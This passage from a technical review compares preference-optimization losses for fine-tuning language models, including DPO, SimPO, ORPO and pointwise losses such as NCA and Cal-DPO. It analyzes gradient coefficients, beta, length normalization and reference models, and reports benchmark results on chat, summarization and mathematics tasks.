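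$$L_{\text{ent}}=\ell\big(h_w(z_w)-h_l(z_l)-c\big)+\Lambda(z_w),\qquad L_{\text{dis}}=\ell_w(\tilde z_w)+\ell_l(\tilde z_l).$$

Disentangled losses are pointwise losses whose score is $\tilde z$. The entangled class is much broader than the pairwise class because it allows a different transformation for each response and an extra term for the chosen response, so it includes CPO and SLiC-HF, which aren't strictly pairwise. Cal-DPO fits neither form as written, since the entangled form doesn't allow a term that depends only on the rejected response.

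The entangled form, taken literally, contains every disentangled loss, since setting $\ell(u)=-u$, $h_w=-\ell_w$ and $h_l=\ell_l$ gives $\ell_w+\ell_l$. The distinction between entangled and disentangled losses makes sense only if $\ell$ is nonlinear, so that each coefficient depends on both responses. Even then, the distinction doesn't determine how training goes, as DDRO's likelihoods on Pythia-2.8B showed.

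### Why pointwise training might do worse

Gorbatovski and colleagues call the average score of a prompt's responses the prompt bias. Once a model ranks the easy pairs correctly, it can reduce a pointwise loss further by fixing the pairs it still ranks wrongly or by moving the prompt bias toward the level that the loss favors. Moving the bias doesn't improve any ranking, but it uses some of the model's capacity, the limited range of functions that a model of its size can represent. With a pairwise loss, moving the bias doesn't directly reduce the loss.

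The hypothesis predicts that pairwise and pointwise losses differ most on tasks of medium difficulty. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to both remove prompt bias and rank the pairs. On a very hard task, it has too little capacity to remove much bias, so both losses produce similar rankings. The hypothesis is meant to explain why pairwise losses scored higher with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while Llama 3.2 3B showed little difference.

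To test the mechanism, Gorbatovski and colleagues built a toy task with 2,000 examples. Each prompt is a random number $x$ between 0 and 1, and each of its two responses is a random number representing its quality. The response with the higher number nearly always wins. They subtracted the pair's average quality from both responses and, in the biased version, then added 0.9 to both whenever $x$ was below 0.5.

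Gorbatovski and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer of one to eight units. Each network takes $x$ and a response's number $y$ and returns a reward score. They used two pairwise losses and four pointwise ones, all at $\beta=1$, and averaged each result over 1,000 random seeds.

They measured prompt bias with the intraclass correlation coefficient,

$$\text{ICC}=2\,\frac{\text{variance of the prompts' average scores}}{\text{variance of all scores}}-1.$$

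The ICC is −1 if all the variation lies within prompts and 1 if it all lies between them. In the biased data, a network that returned $y$ would have an ICC of about 0.66.

Without the added bias, all losses reached the same accuracy at every network size. With it, the results depended on size:

| Hidden units | Accuracy on biased data |
|---|---|
| 1 | Similar, with overlapping uncertainty intervals |
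| 3 | Pairwise losses clearly ahead |
| More than 4 | All losses converge |

The pointwise losses also reduced the ICC, and the reduction was larger with three units than with one. The ICC leveled off at a higher value with the pairwise losses.

This is good evidence that the mechanism can occur, but the task makes it likely. Even the smallest network, with one hidden unit, can rank the pairs perfectly, because $\max(0,\,y+0.5)$ puts every pair in the right order. Removing the bias is harder, since the network must also learn the jump at $x=0.5$. The similar results at one unit must have some cause other than the network being too small to rank the pairs, such as runs in which training got stuck, so they don't support the claim about very hard tasks.

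### Evidence from language models

Gorbatovski and colleagues also calculated the ICC for their best language models. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3.1 8B, the ICC was higher for the pairwise losses, as predicted. With Llama 3.2 3B, the results were mixed on both UltraFeedback and TL;DR.

The TL;DR result is a problem for this explanation. Gorbatovski and colleagues treat this summarization task as easy, like the toy task for a network with more than four units. The pointwise models should then have had enough capacity to remove prompt bias, and ICC should have differed clearly. TL;DR may contain little prompt bias to begin with, but Gorbatovski and colleagues don't measure this separately.

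The ICC is also an imperfect measure because it depends on the margins. In the toy data, doubling every margin without changing the prompts' averages would reduce the ICC from 0.66 to 0.10. Two trained language models can therefore differ in ICC just because one has larger margins.

The incentive to change the level may also have been weak in the training runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best $\beta$ was 0.003 for APO-Zero and 0.0003 for NCA. If training had changed a pair's log-likelihoods by −50 and −150, the shift derivative would be only about 4% of the average coefficient for these two losses, and about 12% for Cal-DPO. Over that range the losses are almost linear, and a linear loss is both pairwise and pointwise. Either a weak incentive has a large effect over a whole run, or the likelihoods moved much further than this, or the gap has another cause.

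Jung and colleagues provide some indirect evidence against the explanation. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on two preference datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. Plain BCE did worse than DPO. Subtracting the running average improved BCE in all four combinations of model and dataset, and BCE then beat DPO in two of them. The subtraction doesn't remove differences between prompts, so it shouldn't have helped much if those differences caused the gap. But Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate and $\beta$ for every method, so the subtraction may partly have made up for settings that didn't suit BCE.

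The effect of prompt differences is clearer when the data isn't paired. If users mostly approve of a model's writing and disapprove of its code, the model can lower a pointwise loss just by raising all scores for writing prompts and lowering them for coding prompts. This doesn't work with fixed pairs, because every prompt has one chosen and one rejected response. To counter the problem in unpaired data, Jung and colleagues give more weight to disapproved responses whose prompts resemble those of approved ones. In a StableLM simulation of such feedback, this raised the win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers from 12.2% to 14.8%, and adding the running average raised it to 16.2%.

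### What would refute the explanation

The most direct test would remove only the incentive to change the level. Cal-DPO suits this test because its level penalty, $\tfrac12(\tilde z_w+\tilde z_l)^2$, is a separate term. If the explanation is right, deleting that term should close most of the gap to DPO on a task of medium difficulty, and adding it to DPO should open a similar gap. If Cal-DPO without the penalty still did as badly after tuning, the penalty couldn't be the cause.

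Adding CPO's extra term to DPO would narrow down the mechanism. That term favors raising the level equally for all prompts, so it doesn't specifically encourage removing differences in level between them. If it did as much damage as the level penalty, removing prompt bias would not be the specific problem.

Researchers could also test the explanation by varying model size on a fixed dataset, provided they predict the result in advance. Predicting it matters because Gorbatovski and colleagues currently judge a task's difficulty partly by whether a gap appears. In their mathematics experiments, pairwise and pointwise losses did about equally well with Qwen2.5-7B, but pairwise losses did better with Qwen2.5-14B. This fits the explanation if the task was too hard for the smaller model and of medium difficulty for the larger one. The explanation then predicts that the gap will close in still larger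 models, once they can both remove the prompt bias and rank the hard pairs. If the gap kept growing after the pointwise models had removed the bias, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

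## Reward scores, their scale and the reference model

Pairwise and pointwise losses both start from a reward score for each response. A developer must choose how to compute that score from the likelihood, what $\beta$ to multiply it by, and whether to subtract a reference model's log-likelihood or a fixed margin. These choices affect how the two gradient coefficients compare within a pair and how much each pair counts relative to others.

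### The two effects of beta

DPO's coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$, contains $\beta$ twice. The $\beta$ in front multiplies every gradient by the same number, which Adam largely cancels. The $\beta$ inside the sigmoid controls how quickly a pair's coefficient shrinks as its margin $\tilde m$ grows. The coefficient is $\beta/2$ at zero margin and falls to half that when $\tilde m=\log 3/\beta\approx 1.1/\beta$, which is about 11 at $\beta=0.1$ and 366 at $\beta=0.003$.

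IPO's coefficient starts at $1/\beta$ and falls linearly to zero at a margin of $1/(2\beta)$. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both losses for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, the best $\beta$ was 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. The table shows how much of the initial coefficient remains as the margin grows, with DPO at the more usual $\beta=0.1$ for comparison.

| Margin $\tilde m$ | DPO, $\beta=0.003$ | IPO, $\beta=0.001$ | DPO, $\beta=0.1$ |
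|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 85% | 80% | 0.01% |
| 250 | 64% | 50% | 0% |
| 500 | 36% | 0% | 0% |

Up to a margin of about 100, the tuned DPO and IPO losses weight pairs almost identically. Both have $d_w=d_l$, so their gradients point in nearly the same direction. Gorbatovski and colleagues don't make this comparison. It is inferred from the formulas and their tuned values, and it holds only if most margins stayed in that range. For small margins, IPO behaves like DPO with a $\beta$ four times as large, because IPO's relative coefficient falls by $2\beta$ per unit of margin and DPO's by $\beta/2$.

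The initial coefficients are 1,000 for IPO and 0.0015 for DPO, so the two gradients differ greatly in size. Adam would cancel this difference, but the training runs also clipped the gradient to a length of 2. IPO reaches that limit if the batch average of $s_w-s_l$ is longer than 0.002, and DPO only if it is longer than about 1,300. Clipping therefore probably affected nearly every IPO step and few DPO steps. Clipping keeps the relative weights of the pairs in a batch but hides any shrinking of the whole gradient over time.

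The best $\beta$ also depends on the task. For DPO it was 0.05 on TL;DR with Llama 3.2 3B, 0.01 on UltraFeedback with the same model, and 0.1 on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. The learning rate matters too. When Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against the learning rate divided by $\beta$, each method's curve looked similar for the 3B and 8B Llama models. This makes sense if the ratio roughly measures how far training can move the model, since a higher learning rate makes each step longer and a smaller $\beta$ keeps pairs contributing to the gradient for longer.

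### The slope of the score

In a pairwise loss $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w-\beta r_l)$, the chain rule multiplies each response's coefficient by the slope of its score, $\partial r/\partial z$. The sigmoid factor is the same for both responses, so the ratio of their coefficients equals the ratio of their slopes.

For log-odds, the slope follows from writing the score as two logarithms:

$$o=\log p-\log(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial o}{\partial \log p}=1+\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

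If $p$ is the probability of the whole response, this factor has almost no effect. At a log-likelihood of −80 it exceeds 1 by about $10^{-35}$, so the log-odds and the log-likelihood are practically equal. The factor matters only when $p$ is the length-normalized probability $e^{z/n}$, as in ORPO. It is then 1.8 for the worked pair's chosen response, where $p=0.45$, and it would be 10 at $p=0.9$. A log-odds score therefore scales up the gradient most for responses that the model already predicts well.

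Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, use this slope to relate ORPO to SimPO. Log-odds are a convex function of $\log p$, so they lie above their tangent line at the rejected response:

$$o_w-o_l\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-p_l}\Big(\frac{z_w}{n_w}-\frac{z_l}{n_l}\Big).$$

The right side of the inequality is SimPO's margin with $\gamma=0$ and a separate $\beta$ of $1/(1-p_l)$ for each pair. In the worked pair it equals 0.316, and the exact difference in log-odds is 0.338. Zhao and colleagues assume that the chosen response has the higher average, but the inequality follows from convexity even without this assumption.

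Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested two other scores. The AlphaPO score is

$$r_\alpha=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\big(1-p^{-\alpha}\big),\qquad p=e^{z/n},$$

which approaches SimPO's score as $\alpha$ goes to zero. Its slope is proportional to $p^{-\alpha}/n$, so a positive $\alpha$ pushes harder on unlikely responses, the opposite of log-odds. The forward-KL score, $-\beta e^{-\tilde z}$, comes from replacing the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the RLHF objective with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

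The next table gives the slopes for the worked pair, leaving out $\beta$.

| Score | Slope | Chosen, rejected | Coefficient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio (DPO) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Average log-likelihood (SimPO) | $1/n$ | 0.010, 0.005 | 2 |
| Log-odds, whole response | $1/(1-e^{z})$ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds, length-normalized (ORPO) | $\frac{1}{n(1-p)}$ | 0.018, 0.008 | 2.3 |
| AlphaPO, $\alpha=2$ | $p^{-2}/n$ | 0.050, 0.037 | 1.3 |
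| Forward KL | $e^{-\tilde z}$ | 0.14, 20 | 0.007 |

With the forward-KL score, the rejected response dominates the gradient by a factor of $e^{\tilde m}=148$. Several papers wrongly attribute this factor to DPO. The dominance is temporary because the score also grows exponentially and soon saturates the sigmoid. At $\beta=0.005$, the push on the rejected response peaks when its log-likelihood has fallen by about 5.5, then quickly disappears.

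In the mathematics experiments with Qwen2.5-14B, average accuracy over six tests was 32.8% for DPO, 31.6% for the AlphaPO score in a pairwise loss and 28.4% for the forward-KL score in a pairwise loss. In pointwise losses, the AlphaPO score gave 29.2% and the forward-KL score 27.5%. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice of score matters less than the choice between a pairwise and a pointwise loss. That fits the results for the log-ratio and log-odds scores, but not those for forward KL. Replacing DPO's score with the forward-KL score lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, while moving the forward-KL score from a pairwise to a pointwise loss lowered it by only 0.9. Part of the 4.4-point difference may come from tuning, since the forward-KL runs at this size used one learning rate, while DPO's was chosen from four.

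### Adding beta to ORPO and ASFT

The original ORPO and ASFT losses have no $\beta$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues multiplied the log-odds by $\beta$ and trained models with both losses after a separate SFT stage. They then compared the best $\beta$ with $\beta=1$, having tuned the learning rate for $\beta=1$ as well.

| Setting | ORPO gain | ASFT gain |
|---|---|---|
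| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B | +3.46 | +8.27 |
| TL;DR win rate, Llama 3.2 3B | +7.0 | +43.4 |

ASFT's gains are so large because it improved little on the SFT model at $\beta=1$. Subtracting the gains from its best results gives $\beta=1$ scores of about 12.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 10.3% for the SFT model, and about 44% on TL;DR, compared with 35.6%.

The coefficients suggest why. Apart from the division by length, ASFT's coefficients are

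$$d_w\propto\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta o_w)}{1-p_w},\qquad d_l\propto\frac{\beta\,\sigma(\beta o_l)}{1-p_l}.$$

At $\beta=1$, $\sigma(-o_w)$ equals $1-p_w$ and cancels the denominator, so the chosen coefficient is always 1, as in plain SFT. The rejected coefficient becomes $p_l/(1-p_l)$, which shrinks as the rejected response becomes less likely. If $p_w=0.45$ and $p_l$ has fallen to 0.1, the chosen coefficient is nine times the rejected one, so training mostly repeats the SFT stage. At $\beta=0.1$, the best value on the 8B model, the ratio for the same pair is only 1.9.

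On TL;DR, ASFT's best $\beta$ was 0.001. At this value, both sigmoids stay close to one half, so the loss is nearly linear in $o_w-o_l$. A linear loss is both pairwise and pointwise, so ASFT's largest improvement came at a setting where almost nothing distinguished its pointwise loss from a pairwise one.

### Length normalization

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO depends heavily on dividing the log-likelihood by response length. Without the division, the models produced long, repetitive text, and their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% when training started from the team's own SFT version of Mistral-7B (Mistral-Base), and from 32.1% to 19.1% when it started from the released chat model (Mistral-Instruct).

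The likely cause is the problem CPO has with pairs of unequal length, so most of the training signal comes from pairs in which the longer response won. Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-likelihood under the trained model was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO lies in between because subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood removes most of the effect of length at the start of training, though longer responses still contribute more tokens to the gradient.

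Length can't fully explain the drop in quality. On AlpacaEval 2, quality fell sharply for both models when the normalization was removed, although Mistral-Base's answers became about 26% longer and Mistral-Instruct's about 6% shorter.

Researchers disagreed in 2024 about whether DPO benefits from length normalization. Meng and colleagues divided DPO's log-ratios by length in an appendix to the SimPO paper, and Zhao and colleagues tried the same change on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both groups also tried subtracting a target margin $\gamma$ from DPO's score difference. The results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge.

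| Starting model | DPO | With length normalization | With target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.0 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 21.7 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 41.9 | 44.3 | 41.7 |

Meng and colleagues attribute the results in the first two rows to the data. Chosen and rejected responses differed more in length in the Mistral-Base data than in the Mistral-Instruct data, where the model wrote the responses itself and their lengths were similar. This explanation doesn't easily extend to the third row, where the model also wrote its own responses. However, a different reward model picked those pairs, and it may have favored certain lengths.

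The Llama gain is also narrower than a reader might expect from the length-controlled score alone. The ordinary win rate, which isn't corrected for length, rose only from 42.3% to 42.4%, while the average answer became about 10% shorter. Length normalization seems to have taught the model to be as convincing in fewer words, which is useful.

### A target margin as a reference model

The last column of that table is less disputed: in none of the three cases did a target margin noticeably help DPO. It does help SimPO, where setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the Mistral-Base score from 21.5% to 16.8% and the Mistral-Instruct score from 32.1% to 30.9%. The difference makes sense once we write DPO's loss without $\tilde z$, using $z^{\text{ref}}$ for a response's log-likelihood under the reference model:

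$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(z_w-z_l)-\gamma_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \gamma_{\text{ref}}=\beta\big(z_w^{\text{ref}}-z_l^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

DPO already has a different margin for each pair, because it trains the model to make the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses larger than it is under the reference model. SimPO replaces these margins with a single constant for all pairs.

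Conversely, Zhao and colleagues treat SimPO's $\gamma$ as the effect of an imaginary reference model whose average log-probability per token is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, by the same amount in every pair. For the formulas to match, that gap must be $\gamma/\beta$, though they write it as $\gamma$. This is consistent with the earlier result that no frozen reference model turns DPO into SimPO, because here the loss divides both the policy's and the reference model's log-likelihoods by length.

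Like IPO's constant target, this gap can't hold for all three pairs when a prompt has three ranked responses. Still, the reading suggests a useful compromise. Zhao and colleagues mix the real reference model with the imaginary one:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta-\alpha\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}}-(1-\alpha)\gamma\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives SimPO and $\alpha=1$ gives length-normalized DPO.

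They combined this with other parts to build RainbowPO. They sorted the changes that DPO's variants make into seven kinds, tested each one and kept those that helped. DPO scored 41.9%. Adding length normalization raised the score to 44.3%, then the mixed reference raised it to 47.5%, a change to the learning-rate warm-up to 48.5%, and contextual scaling to 51.7%. Contextual scaling multiplies each pair's margin by a factor that is larger when the reference model's next-token predictions are more certain, acting like a separate $\beta$ for each pair. SimPO, also trained for three epochs, reached 48.4%.

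The contribution of the mixed reference is uncertain. When Zhao and colleagues removed it from the finished method, the score with GPT-4 as judge fell from 51.7% to 50.5%, but the score with Llama-3-70B as judge rose from 63.9% to 64.6%. They also tuned the parts one after another, so each addition came with another round of tuning. After a single epoch, RainbowPO scored 48.1% and SimPO scored 48.0%.

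### Training without a reference model

In Meng and colleagues' experiments, SimPO took about 20% less training time and 10% less memory per GPU than DPO because it has no reference model. However, DPO needs no more memory than SimPO if the code runs the reference model separately from the training step.

A reference-free loss contains no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so other settings, such as the learning rate, have to limit the movement. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at different learning rates. At $5\times10^{-7}$, it scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 77.0% on GSM8K, compared with 78.5% on GSM8K for the original model. At $10^{-6}$, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose to 53.7% but the GSM8K score dropped to 57.4%. Gemma-2-9B showed no such trade-off over a similar range of learning rates. DPO can also cause forgetting. In their few-shot tests, it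 lowered the same Llama model's GSM8K score from 68.7% to 49.8%, about as much as SimPO did.

The reference model also changes what a large $\beta$ does. In DPO, every margin starts at zero, so a large $\beta$ stops training on each pair after a small change, and the model stays near the reference. In ORPO, the starting margins depend on how the SFT model ranks the responses. A large $\beta$ then stops training on pairs that are already in the right order but continues on the others until their order changes. This would explain why Gorbatovski and colleagues found that log-odds methods don't stay close to the starting model even at high $\beta$. They also found that models trained with a reference-based loss lost less quality at badly chosen settings, although their best achievable quality was no higher.

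### Which pairs receive the weight

When $\gamma=0$, a pair with a margin of $-\delta$ has $e^{\beta\delta}$ times the coefficient of a pair with a margin of $+\delta$, because $\sigma(u)/\sigma(-u)=e^u$. For DPO at $\delta=100$, that ratio is 1.35 at $\beta=0.003$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. This effect changes the relative weights of pairs within a batch, so Adam doesn't cancel it.

On UltraFeedback, the best DPO runs therefore weighted all pairs almost equally, whereas on mathematics, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and 0.05, they concentrated on misranked pairs. Label quality may explain the difference. A program can check a mathematical answer, but a chat pair that the model keeps ranking "wrong" may be mislabeled. However, ORPO's best $\beta$ fell from 0.5 on UltraFeedback with the 8B model to 0.001 and 0.005 on mathematics, while DPO's rose, which is evidence against this explanation.

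Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, describe $\beta$ as a filter for this reason. Raising it strengthens the push on misranked pairs and removes well-separated ones, and a developer can't adjust one effect without the other. They also argue that the right $\gamma$ depends on how far apart the responses in a dataset are. In their test with Pythia-2.8B, lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate on "low-gap" data from 3.2% to 49.5%, but slightly lowered it on "high-gap" data, from 31.5% to 30.2%. The comparison is confounded because they used $\beta=2$ for the low-gap data and $\beta=10$ for the high-gap data. With $\gamma=6$, the chosen response's average token must be 20 times as likely as the rejected response's when $\beta=2$, but only 1.8 times as likely when $\beta=10$.

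Their own loss, ξ-DPO, removes $\beta$ by turning the margin into a ratio. With $a=z/n$ for each response,

$$m_\xi=\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|},\qquad L=\text{LeakyReLU}(\xi-m_\xi)^2.$$

The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and any $\beta$ would cancel out of it. The worked pair has a ratio of $0.2/1.8=0.11$. The gradient treats the denominator as a constant. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. The coefficients therefore fall linearly, as in IPO, until the ratio reaches the target $\xi$, and then nearly vanish instead of turning negative. Removing LeakyReLU lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score on one Llama-3 dataset from 57.5% to 21.7%, even though only about 5% of the pairs started above the target.

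The denominator also reweights the pairs, independently of $\beta$. A pair with average log-probabilities of −0.1 and −0.2 has a denominator of 0.3, compared with 1.8 for the pair in the worked example, so it gets six times the weight at the same distance from the target.

Fan and colleagues set $\xi$ from the ratios that the starting model gives the training pairs, using the 95th percentile for low-gap data and the 99.9th for high-gap data. With this rule, ξ-DPO beat the SimPO baseline by 1.9 to 3.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 in four settings. On a database-query task with checkable answers, the two scored about the same, at 69.0% and 68.7%.

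The rule replaces two numbers with one, but to choose $\xi$ the developer must also know whether the data is low-gap or high-gap. On the low-gap Llama-3 data, using the 99.9th percentile lowered the score from 57.5% to 19.2% and led to repetitive text. The developer can't tell the two kinds of data apart from the ratios, whose 95th percentiles are 0.35 and 0.28 for the two low-gap datasets and 0.33 and 0.23 for the two high-gap ones. Fan and colleagues assign the labels according to which reward model ranked the responses, and they count data ranked by the stronger model as low-gap.

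Another approach is to leave some pairs out of the update altogether. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, rate each pair by its "gradient utility", the squared derivative of the loss with respect to the margin divided by the loss's curvature:

$$GU=\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)+\epsilon},\qquad p=\sigma(\text{margin}).$$

Dividing by the curvature doesn't change the order of the pairs, although it is meant to favor "stable confident errors", where the model is clearly wrong but the curvature is low, over uncertain pairs with high curvature. Without the small constant $\epsilon$, the formula simplifies to $(1-p)/p=e^{-\text{margin}}$. With $\epsilon$, the value still always falls as the margin grows, so the formula ranks pairs exactly as the margin or the DPO loss would.

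Wu and colleagues use a different score in training. They train with NCA, a pointwise loss, so they compute the formula separately for each response, add the two values and divide by the total number of tokens. For small $\epsilon$ the sum is close to $e^{-r_w}+e^{r_l}$, where $r$ is the reward score including $\beta$. The sum depends on the level of the two scores as well as their difference. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give 1.2, while scores of 2 and 1 give 2.9, although both pairs have a margin of 1. If the reference model is the starting model, all reward scores are zero at the start of training, so the ranking is by length alone, shortest pairs first.

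SAGE rescores new groups of pairs during training and updates only on the top-scoring pairs in each group. Rescoring is reasonable because the rank correlation between pairs' utilities early and late in training fell below 0.5. Across five random seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B, SAGE averaged 37.3% on eight mathematics benchmarks and NCA trained on all the data averaged 36.1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. In single runs on three larger models, the gains were between 1.0 and 2.4 points. The largest gain was on the 7B model, and most of it came from two competition tests with only 30 and 40 problems.

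Picking the pairs with the highest current loss scored 36.3% in a single run on the 1.5B model, compared with 37.5% for SAGE. The 1.2-point gap is less than twice the variation between seeds, so it is weak evidence that the curvature term improves on ranking by loss.

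## Controlled comparisons of trained models

Most published comparisons of these losses come from papers that introduce one of them. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, reports that its loss beat SimPO and KTO on Anthropic's HH dialogue data. Such results don't show how the rival losses would perform with equally careful hyperparameter tuning, and choosing a better β alone can raise a score by more than most new losses do.

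Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses, none of them their own, and tuned the settings for each. They say an earlier comparison, *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025), covered fewer methods, used only one model size and kept β fixed.

### Eight losses from the same start

The four pairwise losses are DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, and the four pointwise ones are APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT. For the chat experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations. They then trained each model for one epoch on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting every loss from the same fine-tuned model. They tried at least six values of β per loss, usually with three or four learning rates, and reported the best run. All their experiments together took about 651 GPU-days, enough for roughly 330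 to 650 runs at three to six hours each on eight GPUs.

On the 8B model, the published search grids contain 67 combinations of settings for the pairwise losses and 112 for the pointwise ones, mainly because SimPO was tried with only one learning rate and NCA with nine values of β. This imbalance favors the pointwise losses, because the best of many runs tends to look better than the best of a few.

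### Removing the SFT term

ORPO and ASFT were originally designed to replace the separate supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, so both losses contain an SFT term. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared this single-stage form with a two-stage version on Llama 3.1 8B. The two-stage version first fine-tunes the model on UltraFeedback's chosen responses, then trains it with only the preference part of the loss. Both stages use the same dataset, so the extra stage adds no new text. AlpacaEval 2 scores here and below are length-controlled unless stated otherwise.

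| Starting model | Loss | SFT term in the loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ORPO | Yes | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Fine-tuned | ORPO | Yes | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuned | ORPO | No | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Base | ASFT | Yes | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuned | ASFT | Yes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuned | ASFT | No | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| Fine-tuned | DPO | No | 23.4 | 17.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the two-stage version scored 9.3 points higher for ORPO and 1.9 points higher for ASFT. But adding the separate stage while keeping the SFT term lowered both scores. Dropping the term then raised ORPO's score by 10.7 points and ASFT's by 5.0.

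The coefficients suggest a reason. For the worked pair, with the weight $\lambda$ at 1 and both parts of ORPO averaged over tokens, the SFT term contributes 1 to the chosen coefficient and the preference term contributes 0.76 (leaving out the common factor $1/n_w$). More than half of the chosen coefficient therefore comes from imitation, which the first stage has already done. In the single-stage runs, $\lambda=1$ was the best value and the highest tried, so a larger $\lambda$ might have recovered part of the lost score. An SFT term is also the simplest protection against likelihood displacement, but here it lowered ORPO's score by almost half.

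The first stage needs little data. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model on seven fractions of UltraChat, from 1% to 100%. They then applied each loss to the full set of preference pairs, using the settings that had worked best with all of UltraChat. With 5 to 10% of the conversations, or about 10,000 to 21,000, models trained with these losses reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 scores they reached with all of UltraChat.

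The ranking of the losses changed when the starting models were fine-tuned on less data. DPO and IPO did best with 1% to 5% of the data, and ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO at 3%. The pairwise losses led as a group only above 5%. The settings were not retuned for these weaker starting models, which may explain some of the reordering.

### Scores on chat, summaries and mathematics

The next table gives the best Llama runs. The summarization column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference summary. Kimi K2.5 assigned the MT-Bench scores, which are out of 10.

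| Loss | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | MT-Bench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 4.14 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
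| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

Pairwise and pointwise losses perform about the same on summarization. A pointwise loss has the highest score, and ASFT, also pointwise, has the only low one (87.2%). On the 8B model, pairwise losses average 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and pointwise losses 22.6%, a gap of 5.13 points. ASFT accounts for only part of this gap, which is still 4.5 points without it.

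Choosing each loss's best run on the same benchmark used to report results inflates every score. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore also averaged the top three runs for each loss. By this measure, the pairwise lead shrinks only slightly, to 4.5 points, but ORPO falls from first place to last in the pairwise group, because its best run scored 28.3% and its next two averaged 24.4%.

On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length control, and on Arena-Hard. The table shows two losses from each group.

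| Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, not length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| IPO | 24.5 | 21.8 | 15.9 |
| SimPO | 23.1 | 23.3 | 22.3 |
| NCA | 21.5 | 17.7 | 12.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 22.5 | 18.4 | 12.7 |

Methods in the same group can differ in performance as much as methods in different groups. On Arena-Hard, SimPO beat IPO by 6.4 points, while IPO beat Cal-DPO by 3.2.

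All these scores depend on a language model's judgments. The mathematics experiments with Qwen2.5 avoid that problem because a program checks the final answers. The averages below cover six tests. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and MATH-500 contains 500 harder competition problems.

| Loss | Average, 7B | Average, 14B | GSM8K, 14B | MATH-500, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.2 | 24.0 | 71.6 | 40.1 |
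| DPO | 30.2 | 32.8 | 87.3 | 54.7 |
| IPO | 30.0 | 32.3 | 86.6 | 54.2 |
| SimPO | 28.9 | 31.5 | 85.9 | 54.5 |
| ORPO | 29.7 | 32.8 | 86.9 | 55.0 |
| APO-Zero | 28.4 | 30.8 | 87.2 | 50.5 |
| NCA | 28.6 | 30.8 | 86.9 | 50.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 29.4 | 31.0 | 87.6 | 51.2 |
| ASFT | 29.0 | 30.8 | 83.9 | 51.2 |

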